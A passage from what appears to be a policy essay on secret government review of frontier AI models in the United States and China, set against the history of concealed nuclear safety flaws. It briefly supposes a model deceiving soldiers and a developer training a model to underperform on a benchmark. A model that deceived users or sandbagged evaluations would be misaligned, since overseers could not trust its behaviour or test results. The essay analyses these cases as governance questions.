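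Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument with approval in their joint statement, one day before Altman said the government should decide. Other technology companies and independent experts also say research controls would hurt national security, according to Geller (2026) in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*.

Goldwasser's distinction is good, but the fear of theft poses a problem for it. A spy can steal a finding that a company has withheld from publication, but not research that the company has not done. How much this matters depends on how soon Chinese researchers could make the same discoveries on their own.

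### Whether three companies are easier to control

The NSA failed to control academic cryptography mainly because the academics could publish without its help. Their university was willing to defend them, newspapers took their side, and Congress would not pass a new law for the agency. The NSA had more success when it controlled something people needed, such as a research grant, an official standard or an export licence.

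Three large companies are much easier to influence in this way. They employ foreign researchers and sell to foreign customers, so they depend on export decisions, and in June the Commerce Department had shown Anthropic how quickly it could interrupt the company's business. They can also tell their researchers what to work on. The First Amendment protected Hellman from the government, but it does not restrict private employers. An OpenAI researcher who ignored Chen's instruction would risk being fired. Unlike *The Progressive* and Bernstein, the researcher would have no government order to challenge in court, and so could not sue the NSA.

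Officials and companies apparently kept their discussions private from the summer until the end of November. In 1978 the NSA could not keep two patent applicants, Davida and Nicolai, quiet for a year. Reuters' sources say that AI researchers and cryptographers are frustrated by the pause, but none of them has objected publicly as Davida and Nicolai did.

But the companies' agreement does not bind anyone else. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The gap in ability to make such discoveries may be larger, because the American companies used unreleased models. Even so, the Corson panel's last condition, that the United States be the only source, would be hard to meet for long. Outsiders also now know that there is something to find. Valsorda made a plausible guess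 about where to look using only the agency's own guidance, much as Hansen had worked from public sources in 1979.

The NSA may now need only temporary secrecy. In 1977 it wanted to stop other countries from adopting strong codes, which would have required control for decades. If its aim now is to give everyone time to replace weak codes, a delay of a year or two would be valuable. That aim is a much better reason to withhold the findings from the public than to set up a permanent system of clearances.

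It also does not explain why the NSA should see new findings first. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could be tempted to keep a weakness secret for its own use. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy. Inman, whose agency once weakened the code that American banks used, later said he would have cared more about getting strong encryption to businesses quickly.

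The proposed limits on customers would indirectly bring academics back under control. A university cryptographer in 1977 needed little more than paper and a modest computer, but one who now relies on an American company's AI could find that it won't help with an attack on a widely used code. That researcher could still download a Chinese model and run it without permission.

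## How far Washington and Beijing already control AI companies

Officials in the United States and China now examine some AI models before the public can use them. Chinese law requires companies to accept this. American companies can formally refuse, but in June 2026 they saw what the Commerce Department could do to Anthropic. Much of what is known about either system comes from unnamed sources, and in both countries the reported practice differs from the written rules.

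### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a release review, meaning government testing of a model before its developer makes it available. The review works as follows:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking.
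2. They set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it has chosen together with the government.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Just Security points out that the order also does not state the purpose of the 30 days, though press reports suggest that officials want time to find and fix weaknesses that the model could exploit.

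Developers can legally decline to take part. The order gives officials no power to block a release, and it rules out using this section of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The NSA director has the most important role. The order states that "[s]uch a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. That sentence follows a clause about setting the threshold, but Just Security reads it as a power to decide whether each model qualifies. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), thinks the director both sets the standard and applies it. She objects that nobody outside the agency would be able to catch its errors.

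Liu proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the benchmark, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres take no money from AI companies, so they would have little reason to judge a model leniently. But the Defense Department sponsors them, which makes them less independent of the military.

In 1946 Congress let military officers advise on atomic energy but left the decisions to civilians. The 2026 order reverses those roles, with the NSA director, a serving military officer, making the decision after civilians advise. But that decision leads only to a request for access, while the Atomic Energy Commission controlled an entire industry.

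The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that lied to its users but was a poor hacker would not reach the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that a government store of details about the most capable models would attract attackers.

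Besides the NSA, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early agreements, and the department had reached others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The early agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results.

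### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to agree on the details of the review with AI developers. On 3 August the White House said the resulting framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Policymakers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmark, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

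People at White House briefings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the company keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

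Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. If companies follow this advice, reviewers will have little influence over training, because most of it will be over. They could still ask for stronger safeguards or a smaller list of customers.

The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that people in the industry worried other firms might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining.

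The nonprofit group Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It sued four government offices on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus described as a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

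Companies have good reason to want some of this kept secret. A developer that had seen a benchmark might train a model to do badly on it, and an enemy could learn from the test questions which attacks worry the NSA most. But neither risk explains why the public may not know which companies take part or what law the government relies on.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center in August 2026, he argues that the government now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and approves its release date. No single step created a licence, he argues, but the steps add up to one because every company knows what happened to Anthropic.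 His Lawfare article of 13 October 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders still could not establish, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds for the order against Anthropic: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for that fear, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person worldwide.

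Taking part in testing had not protected Anthropic from the directive. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before the launch. It also says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed officials. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with fair and clear procedures.

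Officials then relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June they let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff work on it again. Four days later they lifted the remaining controls, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic's business therefore depends in part on its continued cooperation with the government.

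OpenAI never received such an order. But on 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner's description fits the practice better than the law. Under a licensing law, releasing an unapproved model would be an offence, and officials would have to follow published rules when they refused approval. Neither is true in the United States today. OpenAI's delay also lasted less than two weeks. A company releasing a covered model over the NSA's objection would settle the matter, but nobody has reported such a release. Companies may be afraid to do it, or the agency may rarely have objected to anything they badly wanted to release.

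Conner concedes that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, but he worries more about favouritism. He gives two hypothetical examples. The White House could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic one, or it could hold back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. Adam Thierer, whose free-market think tank has little in common with Conner's, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" and told Semafor it would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

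VandeHei went further in a December Axios column, writing that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He gave no names, dates or sources. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 might account for most of the "several", so the claim may add less than it seems to, but those cases were public and VandeHei was describing hidden regulation. He approved of it because he thinks no other federal agency has the skills to test the best models properly.

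### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced Trump's choice.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, includes Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according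 to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A few days before announcing the group, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

Clayton, an intelligence chief, now coordinates government policy on AI, a technology that ordinary people use for schoolwork and shopping. A president who thought of AI mainly as a consumer product would probably have chosen the commerce secretary. Still, Clayton hardly looks like one of Lasswell's specialists on violence, since he is a lawyer who used to run the agency that regulates the stock market.

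The task force has no published powers of its own. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported two weeks after its creation that the task force was looking for ways to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This fits the administration's approach since the spring, which Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

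### What Washington orders and owns

The US government demands more of AI companies as a customer than as a regulator. In May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets rules for such work.

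Under the memorandum, security agencies must make sure that no company can switch off, weaken or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must stop using companies that repeatedly violate this policy, whether as contractors or subcontractors, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Without this rule, a supplier could disable a system in the middle of a battle. But the rule would also require a company that discovered its model deceiving soldiers to get permission before making any substantial correction.

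The memorandum forbids security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and it makes commanders responsible for obeying these rules. It also has a classified annex, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the public text contains all the important limits.

Another part of the memorandum resembles Aschenbrenner's programme for protecting the laboratories. Intelligence and defence agencies are to help companies vet their staff, secure their data centres and stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. This help is for "willing" companies, so a company can refuse it.

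The Energy Department runs the government's own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, including Los Alamos, and owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It is combining these supercomputers with cloud computers and the government's scientific data to build a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. Trump's order required the energy secretary to list the available computers within 90 days and the first data and models within 120, according to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that 24 companies had joined by December 2025.

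The platform's rules already mentioned a national security mission, and in the June 2026 memorandum the president told the energy secretary to develop military and intelligence uses through Genesis as well. Nextgov, however, described the aim as purely scientific.

Genesis is still far from the single state project that Aschenbrenner predicted. It trains models for scientific research and relies on companies for the most capable general-purpose models. The government owns the laboratories and many of the machines, but it does not own OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their staff can work where they like. If a president wanted a state project, Genesis would provide secure buildings, cleared scientists and a legal framework to start from.

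### How China reviews models

Since 15 August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice this includes almost every chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps the register, which listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. Regulators can order a service to stop if it breaks the rules.

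The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission headed by Xi Jinping, so its reviewers answer to party leaders. The armed forces have no formal role in approving chatbots.

A technical standard published in 2024 shows what the reviewers want. It lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. It must also prepare 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. A company cannot pass by making its model silent about politics, because another 500 questions cover subjects the model should discuss, such as China's political system and history,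 and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others with their own questions. An employee of one company said it failed at first without a clear explanation, guessed at what to change, and passed only after months. The standard may therefore be a poor guide to what an official will accept.

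The Chinese review covers what a model says about politics and society, while the American benchmark tests whether it can break into computers. The Chinese standard mentions malware, biological weapons and models that deceive people only in a general instruction to pay attention to such dangers. Judging by the published rules, Beijing has much more control than Washington over a model's values, and Washington has taken more interest in what a model could be used to attack.

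### The party, the army and the companies

The Chinese state often has much more influence over a private company than its small stake would suggest. In 2021 a fund linked to the cyberspace administration bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that a similar fund had taken 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary. These "golden shares" mainly concern media and online content. One director in three does not give the state a majority, but it does give officials early knowledge of the company's plans.

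The Chinese Communist Party also works inside companies. Any firm with at least three party members is supposed to have a party branch, and company law requires managers to provide the conditions for it to operate. Some branches influence appointments and strategy while others do little more than hold study sessions, and outsiders usually cannot tell which kind a company has.

The party needs these two methods less than it might seem, because regulators can hurt a company without owning any of it. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech, they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded. The listing would have been the largest in the world. Ma largely disappeared from public life for several months.

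Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to run it. A law passed that year requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. American officials often cite the policy and the law together as proof that every Chinese AI company works for the army.

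Contract records suggest that the Chinese military gets AI through something closer to a market than a system of command. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most, but universities and young private firms also won many. If the military could order any company to hand over its technology, it would have little need to advertise for suppliers. But the study covers only published awards, so it may miss the most sensitive work.

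### Travel limits and export rules

Chinese control over AI staff seems to depend more on unpublished instructions than on law. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive and use the detention in negotiations. People who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings after returning. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, could not travel abroad freely because its parent company was holding their passports.

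No published rule imposes these limits, and the reports do not show how many people are subject to them. The nearest American equivalent is the requirement that people with security clearances report their travel, but they accepted that duty when they took secret work, whereas DeepSeek's researchers were working on models that the company released for free.

China is also formalizing its control over technology exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would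 get a simpler licence. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

The Chinese draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Washington treated this kind of access as an export when it acted against Anthropic in June, so the Chinese proposal, as written, is narrower than the American order. The ministry also published the draft before applying it, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect.

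### What Beijing leaves to private firms

Private companies still build China's best-known models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Local governments and state funds have invested in some of these firms, but the firms' founders choose what to build, and the firms compete with each other for staff and customers.

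Chinese AI companies also publish a great deal. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to use or alter, and that September *Nature* published a paper on how the company had trained it. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, sees "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". The American framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, and Chinese companies have no reason to join it voluntarily.

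A state preparing its AI industry for war would probably keep such work secret. The Chinese government may tolerate publication because it attracts foreign users and makes American restrictions less effective, but the government could later decide to restrict it. The October draft would make that easier, because officials would decide which new releases qualify for the simpler licence.

Companies have sometimes persuaded Beijing to loosen proposed rules. The first draft of China's generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After industry and academics objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that does not reach the public.

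In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The company tried, but persistent technical problems led it to return to Nvidia's chips for training and use Huawei's only to run the model. The next month the paper reported that China's cyberspace administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia made for China. Officials seem willing to accept that a company they value tried and failed to switch chips, but they also give orders that cost companies money.

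### The four tests in both countries

Civilians have the final say over AI companies in both countries. The clearest evidence in the United States is that Trump postponed the review order in May, overruling people who wanted more control. He "just hates regulation", according to a source quoted by Lawfare. The order he signed in June still gave the NSA director a formal role, and no public dispute since then has shown whether Trump would release a model that the director wanted to hold back. In China, party leaders make the decisions, and they also control the army. China therefore looks more like a party state than a garrison state under Lasswell's distinction.

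Washington is in some ways more secretive than Beijing about its control of AI companies. Chinese developers can read the standard their chatbots have to meet, including the percentage of questions a chatbot must refuse, while American developers outside the White House briefings cannot read the framework. However, Chinese citizens have no prospect of finding out what instructions the party gives to companies, and a newspaper that published them would be closed. Americans know about the hidden part of their system largely because officials and company staff talk to reporters.

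Both governments mostly pressure AI companies in cases where they could give orders. The pause in code-breaking research suggests how much Washington can get without a formal order. China has gone further by deciding which chips companies may buy and, apparently, whether some researchers may leave the country. The United States has not placed comparable restrictions on AI researchers without security clearances.

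The largest difference between the two countries is who can reverse a government decision. Anthropic could publicly criticize the June order the day it arrived, and a customer could sue, though the government lifted the order before any ruling. A campaign group has also forced the government to release some documents, though not the one it most wanted. These are weak checks on the government. When Chinese regulators reject a model, the company can change it and apply again, or complain privately to an official it knows. It cannot expect a court to overrule a party body, and after what happened to Jack Ma, few founders would complain in public.

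## Who decided what was safe in secret nuclear programmes

Governments that review AI models in secret expect the public to trust officials to notice dangers and act on them, although no outsider can check. Nuclear weapons and reactors provide the longest record of how well this works. In the United States and the Soviet Union, engineers found serious faults years before anyone fixed them.

### Bombs that should not go off by accident

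The first stage of a typical nuclear weapon is a core of plutonium inside a shell of ordinary explosive. The shell has to detonate at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly and start a nuclear explosion. In a crash, it might detonate at just one point, and a weapon is called one-point safe if this would cause almost no nuclear explosion.

In 1968 Carl Walske, chair of the Military Liaison Committee that Congress had created in 1946, set a numerical standard for one-point safety. If the shell detonated at one point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Even a bomb that meets this standard can scatter plutonium, which is dangerous to breathe in.

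Early bombs were safer in one respect, because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosive until they needed it. In the late 1950s the United States began sealing the two together so that bombs were always ready. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and that an officer told President Eisenhower that its probability "approaches zero".

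A less confident assessment came the next year in a secret study from Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons. Its author, apparently the physicist Carl Carlson, had to collect accident figures from armed services reluctant to supply them. He concluded that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because the military needed its weapons ready for use. He also considered public reaction a danger, since an accident might lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness".

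### The switch at Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup pulled the safety pins out of one bomb and started its arming sequence. The bomb's parachute opened, and hitting the ground triggered a firing signal. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

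Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one "low voltage switch stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The public could not read his assessment until 2013, when the writer Eric Schlosser gave it to a newspaper (KVPR, 2013). In *The Final Switch*, Wellerstein (2013) quotes Sandia staff as saying that people or faults had inadvertently set off the same kind of switch in some 30 other incidents.

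Engineers had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, writes that the modification was on its way to the air force when the bomber crashed. After the crash, the air force stored all its bombs of this type until it had modified them. Stevens, who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, knew of no procedure for checking that such changes reached the weapons on time.

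### Locks for the bombs in Europe

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It keeps part of the arming circuit disconnected until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rebellious officer cannot easily use the weapon.

The idea of controlling nuclear weapons with a coded switch came from the laboratories and Congress. In 1960 two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, briefed Harold Agnew of Los Alamos on new safety components, including a switch that worked only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses. That December Agnew toured bases in Europe with members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who worried about who really had custody of the American weapons there. He realized that the switch could keep them under American control. The committee, which mostly used its access to secrets to demand more bombs, used it here to make them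 safer.

Many officers disliked the idea. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. According to Stevens, some of the military-led committees that studied the question thought guards were enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. They had some reason to worry about reliability, because the batteries for early locks sometimes ran down and left crews unable to unlock their weapons.

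President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO countries until officials had plans for locks. A collection from the National Security Archive shows his government feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces.

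A presidential order came only eighteen months after Agnew's tour, but weapons outside the order took much longer to get locks. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years. In 1990 a submarine crew could still physically launch its missiles without a code from outside.

### Whether the missile codes were zeros

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the air force had kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros from 1962 to 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. When Congress asked, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

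Blair (2015) responded by citing a 1973 manual's instruction to crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and he says the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. He also cited the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the code from the launch centres so that one of the two officers on duty could safely sleep. Crews would then receive the code with the order to fire.

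These documents are good evidence that crews before 1977 needed no code from outside, which matters more than what the digits were. The military's denial, as quoted, does not address that point. Even with the code set to zeros, officers still had to turn their keys to launch a missile. Blair also accused the air force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's order, though the order itself covered only weapons in NATO commands, not missiles in American silos.

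### Sixteen years to deal with old weapons

Two more bombers crashed, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Explosives in their bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The government could not hide either accident, and they led to Walske's standards. Besides one-point safety, he required that the chance of faulty components setting off a warhead in any accident be no more than one in a million.

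Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see whether old weapons met that standard. They found that fire could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor, so current might flow where designers had assumed it couldn't. By 1972 they had a remedy. Two "strong links" block electricity from reaching the parts that fire the weapon. One closes the circuit only after a coded signal from the operator, and the other only after motion like that of a real flight. Tests suggested that each would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If they fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million. A "weak link", a part the weapon needs to fire, breaks in extreme heat before the strong links do.

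New bombs had this system from 1977, but thousands of older weapons did not. Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, had urged Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, to act, and in 1974 Fowler recommended in writing that the government modify or retire the older weapons. Cotter, who had helped promote the coded switch in 1960 and was by then a senior official in Washington, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

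The government commissioned safety studies. According to the National Security Archive, one review found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the weapons would be in some accidents. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, they could study the matter further and wait for better weapons. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's main recommendations in principle in 1979 and began modifying old weapons in 1984. In September 1980, a bomber loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

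Peurifoy and his colleagues briefed about 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990. They finally succeeded by bypassing the usual officials. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who raised the matter with the energy secretary, James Watkins. *The Washington Post* reported the dangers in May 1990, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the most worrying missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers on alert.

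That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the whole arsenal. They reported in December that only 52 per cent of weapons had the strong and weak links, and only 25 per cent had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to detonate in a crash. New three-dimensional computer models also showed that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than experts had believed.

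Some of the delay reflected a conflict between safety and military performance. Insensitive explosive is heavier for the same energy. In 1983 the navy chose ordinary explosive for its new Trident warhead because the safer kind would have meant giving up about a tenth of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads or some explosive power. The physicists wanted the government to reconsider the choice with better data, now that the Cold War was ending, but they did not say it was plainly wrong.

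### One agency for selling and policing reactors

Civilian reactors were far less secret than bombs, so outsiders could join the debate about their safety. The 1954 Act had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging companies to build reactors and deciding whether those reactors were safe. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence to approve the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The commission at first withheld their report, and it granted the construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radioactivity escaped.

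The largest dispute was about emergency cooling. Reactor fuel stays very hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, pumps have to flood the core quickly or the fuel may melt. In 1970 and 1971 the commission tested emergency cooling on a small model in Idaho, and most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The commission issued temporary rules and began public hearings on them in January 1972.

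The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group, questioned the commission's experts for months at the hearings. Several engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules. In December 1973 the commission tightened the rules, for instance by lowering the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests from 1978 went better than the critics had feared, but the critics had been right that the commission was approving reactors without good evidence that the cooling would work.

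Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, while another agency took over research, promotion and nuclear weapons. The weapons got no independent regulator. In 1990 Drell's panel found that the Energy Department official who chaired the main committee on weapon safety was required by law to be a serving military officer. That official was a one-star admiral, and some committee members had two stars. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest.

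### Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. Its cooling system had failed, the liquid had evaporated, and the dry chemicals blew up with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. Wind carried some of the radioactive material about 300 kilometres, over land where roughly 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved some 10,000 of them, many after months of eating contaminated food, and did not tell them why. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. Mayak's own town, Ozersk, was on no public map, so foreigners later named the accident after nearby Kyshtym.

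The Soviet government admitted the explosion only in 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. Medvedev then collected Soviet papers on plants and fish in contaminated lakes. The papers left out where the lakes were and how they became radioactive, but he could work out much of this from the species and the dates.

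The CIA had received reports of an accident by about 1960 and also kept them secret until 1977. The main foreign enemy had therefore heard of an accident that the people living downwind did not know about.

### Chernobyl

Soviet officials at least knew about the Kyshtym accident as soon as it happened, but the operators at Chernobyl did not properly understand the danger in their reactor before it exploded on 26 April 1986.

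Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. In the Chernobyl design, each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so power there rose before it fell. If most of the rods were raised, pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly speed up the reaction.

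Engineers measured this effect in 1983 at a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer's organization told other plants that it would restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but it never did, and the operators' instructions did not explain the danger. An accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had already shown that the design could become unstable. The secret ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear weapons industry also ran that plant. Chernobyl was under a different ministry, and its staff learned little about the accident.

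In 1986 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on the Soviet government's account of the Chernobyl accident and mainly blamed the operators. A Soviet court sentenced three of the plant's managers to ten years in labour camps. The advisers' 1992 revision, INSAG-7, put much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on the failure to tell operators about it. INSAG-7 still criticized the operators for raising far too many control rods during a test, but found that some of the supposed violations, such as running the reactor at low power, had not been against the rules. Soviet engineers altered the rods in the remaining reactors after the accident, so they could probably have done it before.

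### How secrecy delayed repairs

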